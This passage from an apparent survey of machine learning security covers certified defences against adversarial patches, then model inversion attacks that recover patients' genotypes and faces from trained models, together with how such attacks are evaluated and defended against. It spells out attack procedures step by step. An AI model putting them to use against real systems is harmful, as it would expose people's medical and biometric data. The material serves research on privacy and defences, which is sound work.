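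That radius is small. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary picture, each value changes by less than half a step on the 256-step scale. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.7, so both changes fall outside the certificate. Zhang, citing a review of the field, notes that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not scale well to larger ones.

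A certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge and changes many pixel values by large amounts, which puts the rotated image far outside the certified radius. Some later methods randomise the angle instead of the pixel values and can certify against rotations of a flat picture. Turning a solid object is a different kind of change because it brings new surfaces into view. A new texture over a whole object, like the turtle's, changes too many pixels by too much for any of these guarantees to cover. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

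### Certified defences against patches

An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but it covers only part of the picture. Defenders can use this limit. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed having a network classify many narrow strips of a picture separately, then taking a vote among the results. A patch can influence only the results from the strips it touches.

A network can classify a picture 224 pixels wide by taking a vote over strips 19 pixels wide, with one strip starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping round at the edge. A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, touches at most $32 + 19 - 1 = 50$ strips, wherever the attacker puts it. In the worst case, all 50 votes switch from the right class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. If the right class was ahead by more than 100 votes, no patch of that size can change the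 result. This holds for any pattern on the patch, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the weights. However, each strip contains very little of an object, which makes the network less accurate.

PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, slides a mask across the picture, choosing the positions so that at least one hides the whole patch, and classifies each masked version. If the answers disagree, it adds a second mask to find out which answer to trust. If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, the final answer is provably correct despite the patch. On ImageNet, the method had 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the picture.

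The defender has to decide in advance how large a patch to allow for. A sticker that covers 2% of the picture from across the street covers far more from close up, and camouflage over an entire car doesn't count as a patch. An attacker can use a patch larger than the defence allows for, or several patches if the certificate assumes only one.

### Other sensors, successive frames and human checks

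Operators can also try to limit the damage from a fooled network by adding a second sensor, but how much this helps depends on how the system combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a car has two sensors that fail independently, and an attack has a 10% chance of hiding a real obstacle from each and a 10% chance of making each report a false one. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attack hides a real obstacle 1% of the time but makes the car brake for a false one 19% of the time. These figures are reversed if the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, so an attacker who knows the rule can choose the easier goal.

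The assumption that the two sensors fail independently is also generous. It is reasonable for dirt on a lens, but an attacker will look for one object that misleads both sensors, as the dented traffic cone did with cameras and lidar. Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor among the field's overlooked problems. A second sensor still makes an attack harder, because one object must satisfy two sets of constraints.

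Comparing successive frames works best against attacks whose effect changes from frame to frame. A sign classified as "stop", then "speed limit 45", then "stop" again within a second is suspicious. EOT, however, is designed to produce the same wrong label from every angle, so a consistency check would have detected little inconsistency in the turtle's labels. The check can even preserve a false answer once the system has accepted it, as with the hijacked trackers.

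People are good at catching adversarial examples, since by definition they still see what the object is, but it is hard to decide which pictures to show them. If a system sends only its low-confidence answers for review, an adaptive attacker aims for a confident mistake, and the picture never reaches a person. Random spot checks are harder to evade. Checking 1% of pictures gives only a 1% chance of catching a single attack, but a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. An attacker can also make harmless objects set off so many alarms that reviewers stop paying attention. Human review suits a building entrance or a batch of uploaded photographs, where a delay of a minute does little harm, but it is too slow for a car that has to act on a road sign as it approaches a junction.

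## Model inversion: reconstructing private data from a model

Model inversion relies on a model's right answers, whereas an adversarial example makes the model give a wrong one. If a model's output depends on private data, an attacker who knows the output can work backwards to that data. The attacker changes neither the model nor its training data, and in the simplest case only has to run the model a few times.

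### Genes from a warfarin dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can cause uncontrolled bleeding, yet one patient may need ten times as much as another. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference. Medical researchers have therefore trained models that predict the right dose from a patient's genes, body measurements and medical history. They often keep the patients' records confidential but publish the model.

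Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether a published model of this kind reveals a patient's genes. Their attacker knows the dose the patient takes and either a few basic facts (age, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the genes. The attacker also knows the model's typical error and how common each value of each attribute is among patients, since studies often publish these figures.

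The attack tries each possible genotype in turn. It runs the model with that genotype filled in and compares the predicted dose with the real one. If the genotype is the only unknown, each candidate $v$ gets the score

$$p(v) \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{(y - f(v, x_K))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the attacker picks the candidate with the highest score. Here $p(v)$ is the prior, meaning the share of patients with genotype $v$. The exponential measures the fit: $y$ is the real dose, $f(v, x_K)$ is the dose the model predicts from $v$ and the known facts $x_K$, and $\sigma$ is the model's typical error.

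In an invented case, a patient takes 22 milligrams a week and the model's typical error is 7. There are three possible genotypes:

| Genotype | Prior | Predicted dose | Fit | Prior × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 35 | 0.18 | 0.071 | 13% |
| B | 0.45 | 28 | 0.69 | 0.312 | 59% |
| C | 0.15 | 21 | 0.99 | 0.148 | 28% |

The last column divides each score by the sum of all three. The model's prediction for genotype C is almost exactly the actual dose, but the attacker still guesses B, because B is three times as common and its prediction is off by only 6 milligrams, a normal error for this model. A more accurate model would give the attacker more information. If the typical error were 3 milligrams instead of 7, the same 6-milligram error would count heavily against B, and C would be the best guess, at 70%.

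If the attacker is also missing other facts, the attack tries every combination of the unknown values, multiplies the priors of all the attributes, and adds up the scores of the combinations that share a genotype. Multiplying the priors treats the attributes as independent. The resulting guess has the lowest expected error rate given only the published figures, but real attributes such as height and weight are correlated, and the guess can be poor when the correlations are strong.

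Fredrikson and colleagues built the dosing model from the records of 2,644 patients. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would have been right for 36% of them, and the attack was right for up to 58%. A model trained on the records to predict the genotype directly did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common genotype was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the direct model did better.

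The attack was 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting VKORC1 for 853 patients whose records were not used to train the model. Most of its success therefore came from the real connection between the gene and the dose, which exposes any warfarin patient whose dose the attacker knows.

### Survey answers and photographs of faces

The 2014 attack only requires running the model, so in principle it can work on any model whose private input has few possible values. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) tests it on decision trees, which sort people by their answers to a series of questions. One tree, on the model-hosting site BigML, was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak. Respondents were also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner, and the attacker, who knew most of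 a person's other answers, tried to infer the answer to that question.

Of the 332 respondents, 57 had admitted cheating. The 2014 method identified 14 people as cheaters, 12 of them correctly. BigML also let users download the tree, which showed how many respondents had followed each path through it. An improved attack used those counts and identified 12 people, all correctly. On a tree built from 16,127 answers to a survey about marriage, the improved attack inferred who had watched pornographic films, again with no false positives, but it found less than 1% of those who had. The attack was much less precise for people whose answers were not used to train the tree.

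An attacker can easily try every value when the answer is yes or no, but not when the target is a photograph. The face photographs in the same paper have about 10,304 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be roughly $10^{3102}$ possible pictures. The prior is also inadequate, because a table of each pixel's usual brightness doesn't show which pixels together form a nose.

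For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore used gradient descent. Their attacker has a face recognition model and a name on its list, and looks for a picture $x$ that minimises

$$c(x) = 1 - \tilde{f}_{\text{name}}(x),$$

where $\tilde{f}_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's confidence score for that name. The search starts from a completely black picture and takes up to 5,000 small steps against the gradient. It stops early if the cost passes a set threshold or has not improved for 100 steps. This is nearly the same as a targeted adversarial attack, except that there is no original photograph to stay close to. It also has no prior, so any picture that the model is confident about counts as a success, whether or not it looks like a face.

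The experiment used 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people, ten of each, and trained three models on seven photographs of each person. The models were softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and just multiplies each pixel by a weight for each person; a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 units; and a stacked denoising autoencoder with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units. On an ordinary eight-core computer, one reconstruction took 1.4 seconds for softmax regression, nearly 22 minutes for the perceptron and nearly 12 minutes for the autoencoder.

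To test whether the reconstructed faces were recognisable, the team showed each one to three crowd workers beside five photographs from the collection. The workers had to pick the matching person or say that the person was not there. The right person was in the line-up 80% of the time. For softmax regression, 75% of answers were correct overall, and workers identified the person in up to 87% of the line-ups that included them. Workers who had done well on at least five tasks came close to 95%. Results for the other two models, a perceptron and an autoencoder, were weaker but still at least twice as good as guessing. The perceptron's faces were faint outlines, and the autoencoder's were blurred even though the attack on it cleaned up and sharpened the picture at every step.

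Softmax regression is easy to invert because its weights for each person resemble a picture of that person. Training adds a little of each of the person's photographs to those weights and subtracts a little of other people's photographs. The gradient for a name consists mostly of that person's weights, so the attack's first steps produce a rough composite of the person's training photographs. A hidden layer mixes the pixels before the model scores each person, so the gradient looks less like a face.

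The attack also works without access to the weights if the model returns confidence scores, because the attacker can estimate the slope for each pixel from two queries. This worked well on softmax regression and took about a minute. For the two deeper models, each step needed about 20,600 queries at about 70 milliseconds each, or 24 minutes in total. Reconstructing one face would have taken 50 to 80 days.

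### Searching among realistic faces

The 2015 attack fails on modern deep networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three of them, and a separate face classifier recognised the right person in about 0% of the reconstructed images. The attacked networks, however, assigned those images to the right person with high confidence. The search had found adversarial examples, which are far more numerous than images of faces and usually easier to reach by following the gradient.

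The attack lacked the prior that had made the warfarin attack work. Zhang and colleagues supplied one by training an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other, as they did for the generated glasses frames of 2018. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into a picture, and the discriminator $D$ scores how real a picture looks. After training, a small change to $z$ changes the face slightly, so an attacker who searches over latent vectors instead of pixels looks mainly at pictures of faces.

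The generator could still be useless for the attack if the target network found all its faces alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for producing faces that the target network's internal features could tell apart. They then looked for the latent vector that minimises

$$-D(G(z)) \;-\; \lambda \log C(G(z)),$$

where $C(G(z))$ is the target network's confidence that the generated face belongs to the chosen person. The first term is the prior loss, which penalises unrealistic pictures, and the second is the identity loss. With $\lambda = 100$, they took 1,500 gradient steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

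The formula is structured much like the warfarin score. The logarithm of "prior times fit" is a sum of two terms, one for how common the candidate is and one for how well it explains the model's output. The discriminator's score stands in for a true probability, since nobody knows what share of all photographs a given face makes up.

The target networks had learned to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and the generator trained on different people from the same collection. A separate classifier, 96% accurate on real photographs of the 1,000, judged the results:

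| Target network | 2015 attack, first guess | GAN attack, first guess | GAN attack, top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of about 75%, which refers to the top-five figure for face.evoLVe.

A realistic face may not resemble the right person, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a generator that made faces without using the target network. The classifier recognised the right person 0% of the time. In a more informative comparison, the attacker started with a photograph of the victim with the nose, eyes and other identifying features hidden. When the generator filled in the hidden parts alone, the classifier recognised the person 20% of the time. With guidance from the target network, this rose to between 58% and 64%, so the network was providing information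 about the person that the visible parts of the photograph did not contain.

The networks that recognised faces best were also the easiest to invert. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that, given a good prior, an attacker can estimate private features more accurately when more of the model's predictive power comes from them. The warfarin model with the smaller error is a simple example.

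### One generator for many targets

The attack depends on the public photographs resembling the private ones. When the generator was trained on a different collection of celebrities, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, although aligning and cropping the faces recovered much of the loss. Later attacks used more computation per target. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) searched for a distribution of latent vectors for each class, so that the results would be varied as well as accurate, and tested this on faces and chest X-rays. The distribution has to be fitted from scratch for each class, which took at least 35 minutes for one person in a later comparison.

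That comparison comes from Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*. They used StyleGAN2, a ready-made face generator that anyone can download, and attacked many different networks with it unchanged. Their method has four stages:

1. Generate 2,000 random faces and keep the 200 that the target network rates most likely to be the chosen person.
2. Adjust the latent vector behind each face by gradient descent, cropping the picture at random before the network sees it.
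3. Show the network 100 randomly cropped versions of each finished face and average its confidence.
4. Keep the 50 faces with the highest averages.

The random cropping comes from the same idea as EOT, and Struppek and colleagues cite the turtle paper for it. They use it, though, to remove false patterns, assuming that a real likeness survives cropping better than an accidental one. But optimising over random crops can also produce a false pattern that survives them, as EOT does, so the crops in the third stage should differ from those in the second or be more severe.

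They also replaced the identity loss. With the usual loss, the slope for the chosen person's raw score is the confidence minus 1. At a confidence of 0.99 the slope has shrunk to a hundredth of its largest possible size, and the face barely changes any more, even if its main features are still those of the random starting face. The replacement is the Poincaré distance,

$$d = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2g^2}{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}\right),$$

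which compares the network's raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, with a target list that has 0.9999 for the chosen person and zero for everyone else. Here $g$ is the straight-line distance between the scores and the target, $a$ is the length of the list of scores (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $b$ is the length of the target list. As the scores approach the target, $a$ approaches $b$, which is almost 1, so the denominator becomes very small. The loss therefore stays sensitive to small differences, and the search keeps changing the face at high confidence. In one test, returning to the usual loss reduced accuracy from 94% to 76%.

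They left out the prior loss because their generator was trained on photographs of whole heads with a background, while the target networks were trained on tightly cropped faces, so a discriminator would have pulled the results towards the wrong style. Adding a discriminator lowered accuracy to 79%. The generator itself still acts as a prior, since it almost always produces a face.

Against a network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of actors, the method reached 88% accuracy, compared with 62% for the variational attack and 13% for Zhang and colleagues' attack. Producing 200 pictures of one person took about five minutes on a single graphics card. The method even worked with a generator trained on faces from works of art, reaching 73% to 80% accuracy against networks trained on FaceScrub, but only 31% to 40% against those trained on CelebA.

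Plug & Play is still a standard test. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) runs it alongside IF-GMI, a 2024 successor. IF-GMI adjusts the features in the generator's intermediate layers as well as the latent vector, so it can produce faces that no latent vector alone would give.

### Attacks that see only scores or labels

All these GAN attacks need the target's weights. An attacker who receives only confidence scores can instead train a second network on public photographs to reconstruct each photograph from the target's scores for it. The attacker then gives this network the scores the target would output if it assigned full confidence to the victim.

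Many services return only a name. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can be enough to reconstruct a picture of the person. A single label gives an attacker no gradient to follow, but the attacker can find out where the label changes. The attack assumes that the most typical picture of a person lies far from the boundary with anyone else, so it moves through a generator's latent space to get as far from that boundary as it can.

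It begins by generating random faces until the target model gives one of them the victim's name. It then tests $N$ points on a sphere of radius $R$ around that face's latent vector $z$, normally 32 of them, and computes

$$\hat{M}(z, R) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n) \, u_n.$$

Each $u_n$ is a random direction. The function $\Phi$ is 0 if the model still gives the victim's name at that point and −1 if it gives another. The sum therefore points away from the wrong answers, and the attack steps in that direction. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, if the points to the north and east got other people's names and those to the south and west got the victim's, the attack would move south-west. Once all the points on the sphere get the victim's name, the attack enlarges the sphere by 30% and repeats.

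In this attack, moving away from the boundary made the faces more recognisable, whereas the decision-based attack of 2018 stayed near it to keep its changes small. On CelebA, 23% of the faces passed as the right person at the smallest radius, and about 80% of those that reached a radius of 12.6 did. The few that went well beyond that radius passed less often, apparently because the search had begun to fit quirks of the target model.

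Kahla and colleagues compared their attack with three that had more access, scoring each by how often a separate classifier recognised the right person:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | CelebA | PubFig83 | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| KED-MI | Weights | 82% | 62% | 48% |
| Network that runs the target backwards | Confidence scores | 1.7% | 2% | 0.5% |
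| Boundary repulsion | Label only | 76% | 66% | 36% |

KED-MI, a 2021 attack, uses the target network to help train its generator. Like boundary repulsion, it searches for a region of good faces instead of a single point. That probably explains why an attack that uses only labels could beat one that uses the weights. An attacker who has the confidence scores also has the label and could run boundary repulsion, so the poor result for scores comes from the method, which had no generator to keep its pictures realistic.

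Reconstructing each face took 10,000 to 16,000 queries. The 2015 attack would have needed more queries than that for a single step against a deep model, because it had to test every pixel separately. The number is still high enough that a service could hinder reconstruction by limiting or monitoring queries.

### Reconstructing a face from a stored embedding

Every model so far has a fixed list of classes, and for face recognition this is an old-fashioned design. A company that used it would have to retrain the network whenever someone joined or left. Most current systems instead use a network $F$ that turns any face into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. To enrol a user, the system stores the embedding of one photograph. At the door, it computes the embedding of a new photograph and measures the cosine similarity of the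 two,

$$S(z_1, z_2) = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\|z_1\| \, \|z_2\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. Above a set threshold, the system accepts the person.

Inverting a class label reveals something about the people whose photographs trained the network, and the attacker needs only a name or a class number. To invert an embedding, the attacker must first obtain it, for instance from a stolen database. The result reveals an enrolled user, who may not have been in the training data. Companies have treated embeddings as safer to store than photographs, partly because one system's embeddings do not work in another. A reconstructed photograph removes that protection, and users cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

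*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks embeddings with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Earlier diffusion attacks trained a new generator for each target, which took days and produced low-resolution faces. DiffMI uses the same face generator for every target, trained without the target network or any images of the victim.

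The attacker searches for starting noise that the generator will turn into a face with the right embedding. A diffusion model is designed for noise that follows a bell curve. Gradient steps push the noise away from that curve, and each round of noise removal then amplifies the error. The resulting face has halos and blotches but may still match the stolen embedding on the target network. Wang and colleagues therefore prepare 1,000 noise samples that closely follow the bell curve and produce a clear face. They pick the three whose faces come closest to the stolen embedding and adjust them one after another in up to 100 small steps. They stop when the similarity reaches 0.98 or 0.99, roughly the highest value they found between two real photographs of the same person. Further steps make the face match slightly better on the target network but worse on other networks.

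They tested the attack with full access to four recognition networks, using photographs of 100 people from each of two collections. A reconstruction counted as a match if a network accepted it as the person shown in other photographs that the attack had not used. The match rate, averaged over all four networks including the one under attack, was between 75% and 95%. DCTDP and PartialFace were designed to resist inversion, but the rates for attacks on them were 84% to 93%. FaceNet, the oldest of the four networks, was the hardest to invert.

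Ten volunteers also looked at reconstructions made from PartialFace embeddings. They correctly judged whether a reconstruction and a photograph showed the same person 71.5% of the time. They chose the right person from three similar-looking candidates about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

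## How much model inversion reveals, and how leakage is limited

Model inversion searches for an input that the model strongly associates with a class, so it tends to find something typical of that class. It does not copy pictures out of the training set, although a reconstructed face can look like a stolen photograph. Whether the result exposes anyone depends on what the class contains.

### A typical member or a training record

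In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) argue that model inversion does not by itself show a privacy violation. When they attacked the class "female" in a network that sorts faces by gender, they got generic women's faces, which gave no clue whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training set. Inversion produces something like the training data only if all members of a class look alike, as they do when the class is a single person. Even then, the result resembles any photograph of that person, including ones the network was not trained on. In their view, this shows only that the classifier has learned its task. To show a privacy violation, an attacker must at least learn more about the training examples than about other members of the same class. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same argument,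 with an exception for extreme overfitting, where one training example makes up the whole class.

This distinction matters little to someone enrolled in a face recognition system, because an attacker who knows their name and wants to learn what they look like can use any good likeness. Melis and colleagues accept that inversion can reveal a person's appearance, but doubt that a good classifier could hide it.

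Some inversion attacks also meet their stricter standard. The warfarin attack does so only narrowly, but Fredrikson and colleagues found that its small advantage on patients in the training data persisted on average over 100 runs with different splits of the data. The attack on the steak survey meets it more clearly, because it was much more precise for respondents than for other people.

Melis and colleagues' own attack goes further by targeting facts unrelated to the classes. It applies to collaborative learning, where several parties train one model together and exchange updates to its weights instead of their data. One party can study these updates to learn about another's data. While a network was learning to recognise gender or race, the attack inferred whether people in the training photographs wore glasses. It could also detect whether a particular person appeared in a batch of photographs,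 even when half the batch showed other people, with a score of 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its success on images fell once more than about a dozen parties took part. The attacker also has to see the updates during training, which someone who only downloads the finished model cannot do.

### Whether the reconstruction shows the right person

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warned that an attacker might recover a meaningless picture and mistake it for private information. Later attacks used generators that made the pictures realistic, but a realistic face can still be the wrong one. Struppek and colleagues showed three generated faces that a network assigned to the same person, although none had that person's features.

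As in the GAN attacks, researchers usually judge reconstructions with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target network. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test is unreliable because adversarial examples transfer most easily between networks trained on similar data for the same task. An attack can therefore produce a stranger's face that both networks label as the victim.

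They call such faces Type I adversarial examples. A person sees something different but the network's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

To test for transfer, Ho and colleagues gave the second classifier reconstructions that did not show the right person. In one set-up, it still labelled 89% of them as the victim. When they paired random real faces with random names from the training set, the classifier's label matched the paired name only 0.9% of the time. This shows that the second classifier is a poor check, but the reconstructions may still contain some of the victim's features. A reconstruction may have the victim's jaw and eyebrows and still look like someone else, whereas the random faces had not been adjusted towards anyone.

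As a replacement test, Ho and colleagues gave the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 the reconstruction and four real photographs of the victim, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether they show the same person. They used this test to reassess 27 combinations of attack, target network and data, including some with defences. Several attacks had reported success rates above 90%, but none reached 80% on the new test in the main results. In the appendix, one combination averaged 80.7% over three runs.

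| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training pictures | Usual test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play on ResNet18 | FaceScrub | Faces from Flickr | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet18 | FaceScrub | Faces from Flickr | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet18 | FaceScrub | Faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI on VGG16 | CelebA | Faces from Flickr | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLGMI on VGG16 | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |

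PLGMI is a 2023 attack that trains its generator to produce a separate group of faces for each class. It did much better when the generator's training pictures came from the same collection as the private ones, an advantage that a real attacker may not have. The artworks result also casts doubt on the high success rates that Plug & Play reported with a generator of that kind, although Ho and colleagues did not retest that combination. The success rate of the boundary repulsion attack, which uses only predicted labels, dropped less, from 80.9% on the usual test to 72.9% on the new one.

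The first row of the table shows how the usual test can produce such a high figure. Take 1,000 reconstructions, of which 284 show the right person according to Gemini. The second classifier accepts 94.6% of these, or about 269. It also accepts 90.1% of the other 716, or about 645. In total it accepts 914 of the 1,000, which is the reported 91.4%:

$$0.284 \times 0.946 + 0.716 \times 0.901 \approx 0.914.$$

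Only 269 of the 914 pictures that passed the test (29%) show the right person, compared with 28% of the pictures before the test. Passing the test is therefore almost no indication of whether a particular reconstruction is a good likeness.

### How far to trust the new judge

These findings all depend on Gemini's answers. On real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini correctly matched 93.8% of pairs and wrongly matched 4.4%. GPT-5 refused to answer about 80% of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, and then it did about as well as Gemini. For the Plug & Play attack on ResNet18, Gemini 2.5 gave almost the same result as Gemini 2.0, but two versions of one company's model may well make the same mistakes.

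Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. Ho and colleagues showed 300 of them to four people each and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the pictures people accepted, but also 22.9% of those people rejected. In a separate comparison in the same paper, it accepted 15.1% of the pictures people rejected. If these error rates applied to the Plug & Play attack on ResNet18, its true success rate would be only about 8% to 17%, because many of the pictures Gemini accepted would be mistakes. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from a mixture of attacks.

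In the human check, the usual test wrongly accepted 43.7% of the pictures, compared with 90.1% in the row worked through above. One likely reason is that the check left out the 85 pictures on which people disagreed, so the remaining mismatches were probably more obvious and easier for the second classifier to reject. The usual test clearly overstates success, but the amount depends on the judge and on which pictures are included.

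A second classifier can also miss successful reconstructions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and with a robust one, meaning one that had undergone adversarial training. When the target network was also robust, the ordinary classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions and the robust one 90.1%. The paper's explanation is that robust networks rely more on visible facial structure, which an ordinary classifier may overlook. But the robust classifier could share weaknesses with a robust target, so people also need to check its higher score.

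### Rounding scores and limiting information

Early defences tried to make the model's answers less informative. The black-box attack on faces queries the model twice for each pixel to estimate a slope. If the service rounds its confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, both queries usually return the same number, so the estimated slope is zero. In their 2015 experiments, Fredrikson and colleagues could no longer reconstruct a recognisable face with this rounding, and with rounding to 0.1 the attack produced an empty picture.

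Rounding confidence scores barely affects the service, but it only hides the gradient. It does not stop an attacker who has the weights, and the later boundary repulsion attack showed that a label alone can be enough. Fredrikson and colleagues noted that they had not tested attacks adapted to their defences. For decision trees, they found that putting the sensitive question at the top gave the most accurate predictions and left the attack only 1% better than guessing. Unusually, this defence did not reduce accuracy, but they tested it on only one survey.

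Later defences change how the network learns. MID, from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss for the mutual information between the picture $X$ and the network's output $\hat{Y}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] + \beta \, I(X; \hat{Y}).$$

Mutual information measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the picture, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. FaceScrub contains 530 people, so naming one of them conveys $\log_2 530 \approx 9$ bits if all are equally likely. A full list of confidence scores can convey far more, such as the lighting or the angle of the face. The penalty discourages this extra information, but the network must still use the features that distinguish the person, which are what the attacker wants. BiDO applies a similar idea to the network's internal layers.

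Label smoothing changes the targets that the network learns from. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With a smoothing factor $\alpha$ and $C$ classes, the correct class gets $1 - \alpha + \alpha/C$ and each other class gets $\alpha/C$. Lukas Struppek and colleagues found in 2024 that a positive factor helps inversion, even though it makes the network less confident, and that a negative factor hinders it. With $\alpha = -0.05$ and 530 classes, the correct target is about 1.05 and the others are slightly below zero. Training then keeps pushing the wrong classes' scores closer to zero, and the gradients that the attack follows become much less useful.

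This resembles the gradient masking that undermined so many defences against adversarial examples, and the remedy is similar. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* changed the loss in the Plug & Play attack and made its initial steps ten times larger. These are the results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, scored by the ordinary second classifier:

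| Defence | What it changes | Standard attack | Best of standard and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | Penalises information in the output | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | Penalises information in internal layers | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only the later layers on private data | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | Removes some shortcuts between layers | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| Negative label smoothing | Changes the training targets | 10.5% | 69.2% |

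All of the defences still help, though much less than they appear to when tested with the standard attack. Some of the increase under the adapted attacks may be false positives of the kind that Ho and colleagues describe. But for most defences, the reconstructions also moved closer to real photographs of the victim, as measured separately with the face recognition network FaceNet, so the adapted attacks probably do recover more.

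A defence can also look better than it is if it only stops false positives from transferring. On ResNet101, TL-DMI cut the attack's success rate from 84.7% to 34.2% on the usual test, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% when Gemini judged the results. Negative label smoothing cut the Gemini-judged rate further, to 10.5%, and lowered the network's own accuracy from 94.9% to 92.2%. But Ho and colleagues did not use the adapted attack, so that protection may also be smaller than it appears.

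### Whether accurate models must leak

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019 that accurate models are inherently easier to invert, but the more accurate of two models does not always leak more. In the adapted tests on FaceScrub, MID's network was slightly more accurate than the undefended one (95.0% against 94.3%) but much harder to invert. On CelebA, MID's network was less accurate than the undefended one and easier to invert.

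Resistance to adversarial examples may be a better guide to leakage. Torp and colleagues found in 2026 that accuracy on ordinary and adversarial pictures together predicted leakage across three defences with a fit of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A robust network uses features that people can see, which are the ones a recognisable portrait needs. Across a wider set of defences and training methods, the fit fell to 0.32, but it rose to 0.74 when the attacks were adapted and the robust classifier was used to evaluate the results.

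If this relationship holds, making a face recogniser harder to invert may also make it easier to fool with printed glasses. The evidence is a correlation across a modest number of networks, and a future defence may avoid the trade-off.

### Differential privacy and the warfarin trial

The defences so far come without a guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a training program releases. Let $K$ be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

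$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, including someone's record can make any result at most 1.28 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, at 5 it is 148, and at 20 it is about 485 million, which is almost no protection. For neural networks, the usual method caps how much each training example can contribute to the gradients, then adds noise to them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls this the dominant training-time defense against inversion, but says it often makes models less accurate.

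A differentially private model can still reveal that a certain gene is associated with a low dose, because it would learn this without any one patient's record. And if each person contributes several photographs, protecting each photograph does not protect the person equally well. With seven photographs and $\varepsilon = 1$ for each, all seven together can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to $e^7$, or about 1,100. Protecting everything a participant contributes would limit all of Melis and colleagues' attacks, but the joint model failed to learn when they tried this with a small number of participants.

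Fredrikson and colleagues tested how differential privacy would affect warfarin patients. They added noise to the function that the training program minimises and built 100 dosing models at each of five privacy budgets ($\varepsilon$) from 0.25 to 100. At budgets of 1 or less, the attack no longer predicted VKORC1 better for training patients than for others, and it did little better than guessing. At 20, it was almost as accurate as on a model without noise. A second method, which produced an artificial dataset instead of a noisy model, revealed more about the gene at the same budget. The value of $\varepsilon$ alone therefore doesn't show how well a particular attribute is protected.

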